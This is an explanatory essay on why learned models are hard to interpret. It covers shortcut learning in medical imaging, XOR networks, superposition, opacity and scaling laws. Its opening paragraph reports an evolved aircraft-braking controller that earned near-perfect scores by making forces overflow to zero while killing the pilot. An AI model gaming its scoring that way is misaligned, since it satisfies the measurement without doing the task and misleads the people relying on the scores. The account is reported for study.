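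Other evolved designs have depended on things that were useless outside the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts compiled by Joel Lehman and colleagues, includes one from Robert Feldt. In 1997 Feldt was evolving software to control a cable that brakes a landing aircraft. The scoring rule rewarded low forces on the aircraft and its pilot. He expected slow progress, but he almost immediately got solutions that were suspiciously close to perfect. Their braking would have killed the pilot, but they got the best scores because the force was too large a number for the simulation to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero.

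### Sex from a photograph of the eye

In medicine, nobody can play out a case thousands of times to check whether a network was right. It is also harder to tell whether a surprising result comes from the patient's body or from how the image was taken.

Researchers at Google wanted to estimate the risk of heart disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images from 284,335 patients to predict factors such as age, blood pressure, smoking and sex. They could reasonably expect some success with blood pressure, which affects blood vessels that a camera can see. The network also distinguished men's retinas from women's with an *AUC* of 0.97, although eye specialists knew of no way to do this.

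AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. For a model that predicts sex, it is the probability that a randomly chosen man gets a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.97 does not mean the model is right 97% of the time, though people sometimes report it that way.

Poplin and colleagues tried to find out what the network was using by making heat maps of the parts of each image that contributed most. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. This is limited evidence, because the maps came from separate, smaller networks trained for the purpose, and they do not show whether the disc's size, colour or shape matters.

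The result also needed testing elsewhere, because both sets of test patients came from the same two sources as the training images. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated it. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close to the original result with a commercial tool that required no programming, then tried their model at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on only a few thousand images in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*.

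| Network | Tested on | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | New patients, same sources | 0.97 | not given |
| Korot and colleagues | New patients, same source | 0.93 | 86.5% |
| Korot and colleagues | Moorfields, all patients | not given | 78.6% |
| Korot and colleagues | Moorfields, no disease at the fovea | not given | 85.4% |
| Korot and colleagues | Moorfields, disease at the fovea | not given | 69.4% |
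| Delavari and colleagues | New patients, Vancouver | 0.79 | 72.1% |

The drop at Moorfields came almost entirely from patients with disease at the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp central vision. In the other patients, the model did about as well as before, even though the images came from a different model of camera. This is fairly good evidence that it was using the eye itself rather than a shortcut, and that the area around the fovea matters.

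Delavari and colleagues went further than anyone else in describing how a network tells men's retinas from women's. They used heat maps, and images altered to shift the network's prediction toward male or female, only to suggest features to measure, and came up with 14. Nine differed between men and women in a set of 100 new images, and five of the nine differed again in another 400. Men's retinas had slightly more branching blood vessels and a slightly darker area around the optic disc.

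All five differences were small. The largest was in the number of points where vessels meet or end. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would have more of these points than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time. A network may well combine many such weak clues, but the study did not show that its network used these five, because the researchers did not change them one at a time and check how the network's answers changed. Even so, 26 ophthalmologists who had guessed sex at chance level did clearly better than chance after researchers taught them to look for the newly found features.

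By 2026 the explanation was still incomplete. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) report that a formula based on 42 measurements, such as the angles of the vessels and the colour around the optic disc, correctly identifies the sex of 80.4% of people over 40. They describe the features behind the networks' better results as still elusive. A study of disease detection, *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also gives some reason for caution about retinal networks in general. It found signs that networks previously trained on images are sensitive to the retina's size and position in the picture, which depend on the photographer and the camera.

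### Race from X-rays

Most radiologists believed that they could not identify a patient's race from an X-ray, and that race was irrelevant to reading one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category rather than a biological one. On chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99, and it was still 0.96 to 0.98 when they trained a network on one large collection and tested it on another. The networks also did well on CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

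The researchers then tested one explanation after another:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast tissue | Predict race from breast density and age alone | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Several of these together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.65 at most |
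| Different diseases | Use the network only on X-rays with no abnormality | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the image | 0.94–0.96 |
| Different diseases | Train the network on data with equal rates of disease | 0.75 |

Most of these results are evidence against the explanation being tested. The last result fits this pattern less well, perhaps because differences in disease matter more than the other tests suggest, or perhaps because the network had fewer images to learn from.

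Changing the images did not isolate the source either. Networks usually did nearly as well with only one ninth of an image, and removing any one ninth made little difference. They could even learn the task from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The information seems to be redundant, as it was in Collins's parser and in the network with the sentiment unit.

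Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the networks were not relying on local differences in how hospitals take images, because the ability carried over to other hospitals. This does not quite follow, because if hospitals in general tend to use different equipment or positions for different groups of patients, a network could rely on that at every hospital.

Several later studies suggest that AI predictions of race from medical images depend partly on other factors. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex remained accurate at another institution, but predictions of race did not, and the researchers attributed any success in predicting race to other characteristics that differed between the groups. In *Not So Black and White* (2023), Bachina, Garin and colleagues made a similar argument about chest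 X-rays. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the settings used to take and process an image affect the predictions, and that correcting for them reduces how often diagnostic models miss disease in some groups.

*RadDiff* (2026) investigated how a network predicts race from X-rays, using a program that describes in words how two sets of images differ. The researchers trained a network to predict race, then compared the images of White and Asian patients on which it was most confident. They concluded that non-biological differences largely drive the predictions. Such a comparison is a good way to find possible causes, but it does not prove that any one of the differences caused the network's answers. Images may not be the only source of this information, since Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?*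 that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

The networks usually predict race correctly, even at new hospitals. It is much less clear whether this reveals anything about bodies, and evidence since 2022 mostly suggests that the predictions depend on how people make and process the images. Gichoya and colleagues also suggested that diagnostic models appear to use race to produce different results for different groups, but their experiments do not establish this because they tested networks trained to predict race. A network trained to find disease might contain the same information without using it, a limitation that also applies to the probes of BERT and ELMo.

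### Horses, hospitals and tanks

In some other cases, researchers have identified the shortcut a model used. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined an image classifier that recognised horses about as accurately as a deep neural network. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements.) Heat maps showed that for many horse pictures, the classifier relied on the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had a line of text naming their source.

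The researchers then removed the text from a picture of a horse, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the text onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The held-out test did not reveal this because its pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same text in the same place.

A similar fault can be more serious in medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two places but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

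About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Another network could tell which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A model can therefore get a good score without knowing anything about lungs. Suppose, with simpler numbers, that hospital A has 300 cases in 1,000 images and hospital B has 10 in 1,000. A model that gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one will rank a random case against a random healthy patient as follows:

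- Case from A, healthy patient from B: 300/310 × 990/1,690 = 0.57, ranked correctly.
- Both from the same hospital: 0.42, a tie, which counts as half.
- Case from B, healthy patient from A: about 0.01, ranked wrongly.

The AUC is 0.57 + 0.21 = 0.78. With the real figures, Zech and colleagues got 0.861 by sorting the images only by hospital. The network did better than that and was still useful in Indiana, so it had also learned something about pneumonia, but its score on the pooled images did not measure how much.

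People often illustrate this danger with an unconfirmed story about an army that trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly on the held-out pictures but fails in use. All the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognise the weather. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story, which disagree about the weather, the decade and even the army, and found no record of the original experiment. It could have happened, but the horses and the pneumonia study illustrate the same danger and have data behind them.

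### How researchers tell the difference

The most obvious check is to test the model on data from somewhere new, since accidental patterns in one collection will usually be missing from another. This check exposed the pneumonia network, and it supported the finding about sex and the retina. But a lower score does not prove the model used a shortcut, because the new cases may just be harder, as the diseased eyes at Moorfields were. A shortcut can also go undetected if the new data contains the same pattern. For example, a second hospital that also uses portable machines mainly for its sickest patients is a poor test of whether a network is detecting the disease or the machine.

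Changing the input gives more specific evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected that their model was using the text in the corner, so they changed only that text, and the model's answer changed. Running the same model on an edited image shows what that model depends on. Gichoya and colleagues instead trained new networks on many of their filtered images, which shows that those images contain information about race, but not that the original networks were using it.

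Researchers can also learn from retraining a model after breaking or strengthening the suspected connection in its training data. Zech and colleagues strengthened the connection by choosing images so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. The retrained network did better on new images from the same mixture but no better on images from Indiana, as one would expect if the improvement came from recognising the hospital. The results of breaking a connection are easier to misinterpret, because doing so often means discarding data, and the model may find another shortcut, as BERT did with passive sentences.

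Each of these checks except the first requires someone to suspect the right thing. Lapuschkin and colleagues could remove the text because they had seen it on a heat map, and text in a corner is easy to recognise once highlighted. Heat maps have helped much less with race, because there is no single place on the X-ray to highlight.

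## Why can programmers not read what was learned from the model itself?

The researchers who trained networks to predict race from X-rays had every weight on their computers. They could print any number, repeat any calculation, or stop halfway and look at the intermediate results, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a living brain. Yet they could not say what the networks were using to make their predictions. Even for a very small network, a complete list of the weights can leave that question open.

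### A rule hidden in seven numbers

*Exclusive or* is the rule that an output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit like the e-mail model cannot compute it, but a network with two middle units, p and q, can:

- p = max(0, 0.8x + 0.8y)
- q = max(0, 2.5x + 2.5y − 2.5)
- output = 1.25p − 0.8q

Anyone who has read these three lines has read the whole network. They do not mention "exactly one", and neither p nor q computes it. The quickest way to find the rule is to try every input:

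| x | y | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0 |

With a little algebra, a person can also work out how the network does it. The value of p is proportional to the number of inputs that are on. The value of q stays at zero unless both are on, and then it is just large enough to cancel p. But y has no single effect on the output. Turning on y raises the output if x is off and lowers it if x is on, although both weights on y are positive.

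Trying every input worked only because there were four. A picture made of 10 × 10 black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Working out what each unit does also gets much harder in larger networks, for several reasons.

### What the training objective leaves open

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". For exclusive or, the objective might be to make the squared errors on the four rows of the table as small as possible. The network above gets a perfect score, and so does this one:

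output = 0.5 × max(0, 2x − 2y) + 2 × max(0, 0.5y − 0.5x)

Here one unit responds to x without y, and the other responds to y without x. This network compares the inputs, whereas the earlier one counts them, and nothing in the objective favours either method. If both inputs are 0.5, however, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0.

A model's method can also change during training while its answers to the training examples stay right. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* describes how Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards of OpenAI tried to train language models to add. The models memorised the sums they saw and failed on new ones. Then the researchers accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and found a model that could add.

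### Many settings, one function

The numbers 0.8 and 2.5 in the counting network are arbitrary. If someone doubles every number that goes into p and halves the number that p is multiplied by afterwards, the output never changes. Removing this kind of scaling from both units leaves a much clearer formula:

output = max(0, x + y) − 2 × max(0, x + y − 1)

Networks that use other non-linear steps have disguises of their own. Many older ones use *tanh*, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and has the property that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A unit with incoming weight w, constant b and outgoing weight v contributes v × tanh(wx + b) to the next layer. Reversing the signs of all three numbers gives (−v) × tanh(−wx − b), which is the same contribution. In a layer of n such units, each can have its signs reversed or not, which makes 2ⁿ combinations. The units can also swap places in n! orders, as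 long as each keeps its own weights. If no two units are alike, the number of different settings that compute exactly the same function is therefore:

n! × 2ⁿ

That is 8 settings for two units, about 3.7 billion for ten, and about 10¹⁸⁸ for a hundred.

These copies make it pointless to look up one weight and ask what it is for, or to compare two trained networks number by number. But they explain less than they may seem to about why networks are hard to read, because anyone who understood one copy would understand them all. A programmer can also rename the variables and shuffle the subroutines of an ordinary program in an enormous number of ways without making it mysterious.

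### Different functions with the same score

The disagreement between the counting and comparing networks is more serious, because they are different functions that fit the same examples. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the *Rashomon effect*, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. Suppose a statistician has 30 measurements and wants the best formula that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many usually come within 1% of the smallest error. Breiman illustrated this with three such formulas. Only one measurement appeared in more than one of them, and its weight was −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other.

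He had seen the same thing in practice. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with different random starting weights, the runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on held-out data. He also described a study of 155 hepatitis patients in which a doctor had picked out four of 19 measurements as important. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated a similar analysis on 500 random resamplings of the same patients, and none of the four appeared in more than 60% of the results. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, report that many real datasets have this property.

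D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured the effect in larger networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a weak predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

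They also compared the copies' individual answers. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs, but on 51% of photographs from a collection that shows objects in unusual settings. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the copies disagreed on 24.5% of the ordinary photographs when only the kinds of object found in both collections were counted. The copies were also right only 26% of the time on the unusual photographs, which gave them many more chances to be wrong in different ways. Still, they had learned noticeably different things from the same data, and the usual test could not reveal this.

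The Rashomon effect does not by itself make a model hard to read, because it also affects models that anyone can read. One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two parameters. One is the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease, and the other is the number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the data reveal only that difference. Here are two possibilities that both give growth of 0.2 a day:

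| β | D | Growth rate early on | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 4.5% |

A health official could understand both versions completely and still be unable to tell from the early cases which one to prepare for. Doctors could find out by measuring how long patients stay infectious. A neural network's parameters don't stand for things like the length of an infection, so it is much harder to know what to measure.

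Researchers disagree about why training so often finds a function that works on new data, when so many functions fit the training data. According to classical statistics, a model with too many parameters should match accidents in its training examples and do badly on new data. But in 2018 Mikhail Belkin and his colleagues found that as certain models grew, their error on new data fell, rose and then fell again. Belkin suspects that the smoothest curve through the data tends to work best and that larger models are more likely to find it. Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge, argued with her colleagues that the pattern comes from measuring a model's complexity by counting its parameters, and that with a better measure the old statistics may still hold. MIT Technology Review reported in 2024 that such disputes were far from over. Even if researchers settled this one, they would understand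 training in general better but would not necessarily know what any particular model had learned.

### One unit, several meanings

In Samuel's checkers program, each term had one meaning because Samuel had written it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a unit in a large network that may respond to city names, date formats, pieces of computer code and people's names. People who look inside large networks often find units like this. It is also common for one concept to be spread across many units.

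This can happen even in a network with plenty of room. Suppose that a layer has two units and has to record whether a text is in French (f) and whether it mentions a dog (g). It could use one unit for each, but it could also use these two:

- unit 1 = 0.6f + 0.8g
- unit 2 = −0.8f + 0.6g

Both units now respond to French and to dogs, but no information is lost. The next layer can recover f exactly as (0.6 × unit 1) − (0.8 × unit 2), and g as (0.8 × unit 1) + (0.6 × unit 2). Each concept has a *direction*, (0.6, −0.8) for French and (0.8, 0.6) for dogs. The two directions are still at right angles, but they no longer line up with the units, so a person who examines the units one at a time sees a mixture of the two concepts in each.

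A layer is even harder to interpret if it has to represent more features (properties of the input that the model tracks) than it has units. As *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, there are then too few units for each feature to have its own. A layer has one dimension for each unit, and *superposition* means representing more features than dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

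Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with three features and two units. The directions are 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer adds up the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies this total by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with zero:

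| Features present | Total in the two units | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the scheme recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel, so the result is the same as if none were present. The scheme therefore works well for features that seldom occur together, which is presumably true of most specific things in text.

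An even smaller example shows how much a network can gain by representing two features with one unit. Suppose a layer has only one unit, and two unrelated features, A and B, each occur in 1% of inputs. If the unit represents only A, the network misses B in 1% of inputs. If the unit instead outputs 1 for A and −1 for B, the network is wrong only when both occur, which happens in 0.01% of inputs.

This kind of sharing can also make a probe's results misleading. A linear probe can recover at most half of the variation in A from the shared unit, however rare the features are, because it cannot replace negative values with zero. Hewitt and Liang recommended simple probes for good reasons, but Shi and colleagues warn that a low score from one does not prove the information is absent.

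Large layers have far more room for this than two or three dimensions suggest. A space of 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 directions that are all exactly at right angles to one another. But among a million directions chosen at random in that space, a typical pair will overlap by only about 0.03, on a scale where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction, and almost certainly every pair will be at least 75 degrees apart. According to *Representational Capacity* (2026), the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

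*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that small artificial networks definitely use superposition in at least some situations. The evidence about large language models is less direct. Units with several meanings do not prove it, because the French-and-dogs layer has such units without any overlap. *Representational Capacity* cites the millions of features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model with far fewer dimensions. However, researchers choose in advance how many features such a method will look for. Shi and colleagues also report that versions of the method whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well on several common tests. Not all overlap comes from a lack of space, either. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that features with related meanings may overlap because they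 are related. Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis, which seems fair, although it is hard to see how a model could keep track of everything in ordinary text without something like it.

### Size, and patterns without names

By 2024 the largest language models had up to a trillion parameters. Reading a trillion numbers at one per second would take about 32,000 years. The main difficulty, though, is that a person usually can't look up a single parameter and say what it means. A linguist can do this with any rule in a treebank grammar, even though those grammars are also long.

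Breiman's *random forests* show how a model can be hard to understand even when all its parts are visible. A forest is a collection of 50 or 100 decision trees, each built with some randomness, that vote on the answer. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for being easy to interpret and forests an F. He had once shown a tree about delays in criminal cases to a room of Colorado judges, who understood it well enough to start blaming one district. Forests have no superposition, and every question in every tree can be read, but a person would have to follow as many as a hundred separate lines of reasoning to see why a vote came out as it did. Large networks have many more parts, and the meaning of each part is usually unclear as well.

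Some of what a model learns may also have no name. Barez and colleagues define a *concept* as a distinct unit of information that recurs in different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) mentions directions that steer what a model does but do not translate into words from its vocabulary. It is hard to judge how common such things are, because researchers have mostly looked for concepts that people already understand. A list of the features people have labeled will therefore make a model look more human than it is.

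People may later name a pattern that has no name now. Backgammon players named "slotting" and "splitting" because those moves kept coming up. But somebody first has to notice what the pattern's instances have in common, and this was already difficult with some of the subcategories of verb phrases that Petrov's parser learned.

### What "opaque" means

The philosopher Paul Humphreys developed a widely used definition of opacity for computer simulations, such as those of the weather. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter to whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the limits of human minds prevent the person from ever knowing them all.

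Under this definition, opacity depends on who is looking and when. Turing's small program in Manchester was opaque to visitors but not to Turing. The exclusive-or network is opaque to most people until they work through the table. Humphreys also says that a simulation would stop being opaque in this way if mathematicians found an exact solution to its equations.

Whether a model is opaque depends on which elements count as relevant. If every multiplication counts, then any long calculation is essentially opaque, including one that adds up a supermarket's sales for the year, and learned models are no different. If only the general method counts, a weather simulation is fairly transparent because people wrote its equations, while a language model is opaque because nobody knows its methods, though it might stop being opaque once somebody works them out. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart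 (2021) considers Humphreys's definition too narrow and suggests thinking of opacity as a tendency to resist knowledge and understanding. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that it comes in degrees. Both suggestions fit learned models well. Samuel's list of weights was a little hard to understand, Magerman's decision trees were harder, and a modern language model is much harder still.

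The sociologist Jenna Burrell offered a more practical division in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). She distinguished three reasons why people may be unable to understand an algorithm:

- A company or government keeps it secret.
- They lack the technical skills to read it.
- Large learned models work in ways that do not fit the scale and style of human reasoning.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) builds on earlier work but puts more weight on the complexity of whole products. A chatbot's reply may depend on its original training text, several later rounds of training, and filters that other people added afterwards, so no one person understands the entire system.

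Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A law could force a company to publish its weights, and a course could teach people to read the code. Neither would help the company's own engineers, who already have the weights and wrote much of the code.

### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Some people think that this last kind of opacity is the price of what makes language models useful. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, defends a very strong version of this idea with a proof by contradiction:

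1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of readable rules that described its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an *expert system*, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that followed IF-THEN rules based on interviews with experts.
4. Expert systems are much weaker than language models.
5. This is a contradiction, so no such rules exist, and the valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

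The weakest step is probably the move from the third to the fourth. Historically, the rules that experts managed to write down were not good enough, but other readable rules could still be better. Parsing provides a small-scale counterexample. Charniak's treebank grammar was a set of readable rules, and it worked well because he took them from a treebank instead of asking a grammarian for them.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premises could support. Even if no set of rules captures everything a model can do, a set might miss only one ability in a hundred, and that ability might be minor.

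Cheng argues that the deeper reason IF-THEN rules fail is that skilled behaviour involves many quantities that continuously affect each other. For example, the best wrist angle for Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*, depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, and so on. A list of separate rules may well be hopeless here, but there are other kinds of explanation. In the epidemic model, the numbers of susceptible and infected people also continuously affect each other, and three short equations describe the whole process.

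Cheng also says that a language model cannot explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. But the theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove. It does not prevent a program from containing a complete description of itself, and programmers have long written programs that print their own code.

A more modest claim is easier to defend. Cheng cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. This makes sense, since a summary leaves things out, but those inputs may not be ones anyone cares about. Cheng also accepts that partial explanations can be valuable.

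Breiman thought that accuracy generally requires complexity. He compared forests with single trees on ten data sets, and the forests made fewer errors on all of them, though the size of the advantage varied a lot. In recognising printed letters, the error rate was 12.4% for a single tree and 3.4% for a forest, so choosing the readable model would have meant more than three times as many errors. In diagnosing diabetes, the rates were 25.3% and 24.2%, so a tree that a doctor could read did almost as well as the forest. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that simplicity and accuracy need not conflict in the way Breiman feared.

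A network's ability can be hard to explain at first and become explainable later. Researchers have worked out how small networks learned to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Explaining the method did not make the networks any worse at it. Cheng could reply that modular addition is too simple to count, and nobody has a comparable explanation of most of what a large language model does. But the addition networks were also unexplained lists of numbers until researchers worked out their method.

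## Could the abilities of large language models have been predicted?

Turing thought that a teacher who could not see inside a learning machine might still predict some of its behaviour. Researchers can predict well how good a large language model will be, on average, at guessing the next piece of text, but they have had much less success predicting what else it will be able to do.

### The part that follows a curve

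Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A model's *loss* is its average surprisal per token on text it was not trained on. Researchers usually calculate surprisal with natural logarithms, so a token to which the model gave probability p has a surprisal of ln(1/p).

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls along a power curve as the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the amount of computation grows. Researchers call such curves *scaling laws*. Some held while the quantity grew more than ten-million-fold, and details such as the number of layers made little difference within a wide range. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exponents as about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for training text. Ten times as many parameters therefore multiply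 the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, provided nothing else is in short supply. Ten times as much text multiplies it by 0.80.

A later formula, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), combines the two:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict writing perfectly. The second term is the price of a model that is too small, and the third is the price of too little text. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to finished training runs. For one large collection of web text, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) arrived at E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353, which gives:

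| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.57 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.18 | 11% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 2.01 | 13% |

The last column is e to the power of minus the loss. Computation grows roughly as N × D, so each row takes about 100 times as much computation as the one above. Enlarging the model without adding data soon stops helping. With 20 billion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 2.22.

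A company can use such a curve to estimate from small training runs what a large one will achieve. But the curve only summarizes past experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating it as a local fit instead of a universal theorem. Kaplan and his colleagues had concluded that most extra computation should go into larger models, but the 2022 formula put the best size for the computing budget of DeepMind's Gopher at about 40 billion parameters, and Gopher had 280 billion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the 2022 formula also predicts loss less accurately as the gap in computation grows between the runs used to fit it and the run being forecast.

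### What the curve leaves out

The formula predicts a model's loss, which is an average over every kind of text, and has no separate term for arithmetic, translation or law. A model's score on one kind of text can change a great deal without moving the average much.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out how odd it is that a model's overall performance improves predictably with size while its specific abilities are hard to predict. Their best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The researchers compared this difference in predictability to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than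 the average for a season.

A forecaster also has to know which abilities to forecast. People can put nearly anything into a language model, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody tries the right input. Ganguli and colleagues tried using language models to recommend products, which people normally build special programs to do, and were surprised that larger models did it better. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had given GPT-3 extra training for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to get it to discuss any topic they liked.

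### Abilities that people found by asking

A *prompt* is the text that a person gives a language model to continue. Given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a good model continues with "maison", although its parameters have not changed and nobody has told it to translate into French. Learning from examples in the prompt this way is called *few-shot prompting*.

In hindsight, it is easy to see why training on prediction could produce this ability. Ordinary text is full of glossaries, tables and lists, and a model that picks up the pattern from the first few entries will predict the later ones better. Networks learned grammar for a similar reason. The ability was not a complete surprise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers had used prompts with earlier models, and OpenAI tested GPT-3 this way on purpose. But nobody knew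 in advance exactly which tasks it would work for.

GPT-3's builders were also wrong about at least one of its failures. One test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its builders suggested that its design, or its training to predict only the next word, might be the cause, and proposed trying a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM, which kept the ordinary left-to-right design but had 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

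Researchers took longer to discover step-by-step reasoning. If the examples in a prompt include the working as well as the answers, a large model will write out its own working for a new problem, and it gets more problems right. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it may not be able to solve a problem with many steps in one prediction. When it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next step. In Google's LaMDA models, writing out the working began to help with mathematical word problems only at about 68 billion parameters.

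In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was enough to improve the answers of a version of GPT-3, without the examples. The first GPT-3 models were about two years old by then, and users and outside researchers had worked out much of this for themselves. Anyone who had tested the models only by asking for immediate answers would have underestimated them. Scaling curves could not have corrected this mistake, because the improvement came from changing the question.

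### Did the abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it:

| Ability | Model | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | LaMDA | 68 billion |
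| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
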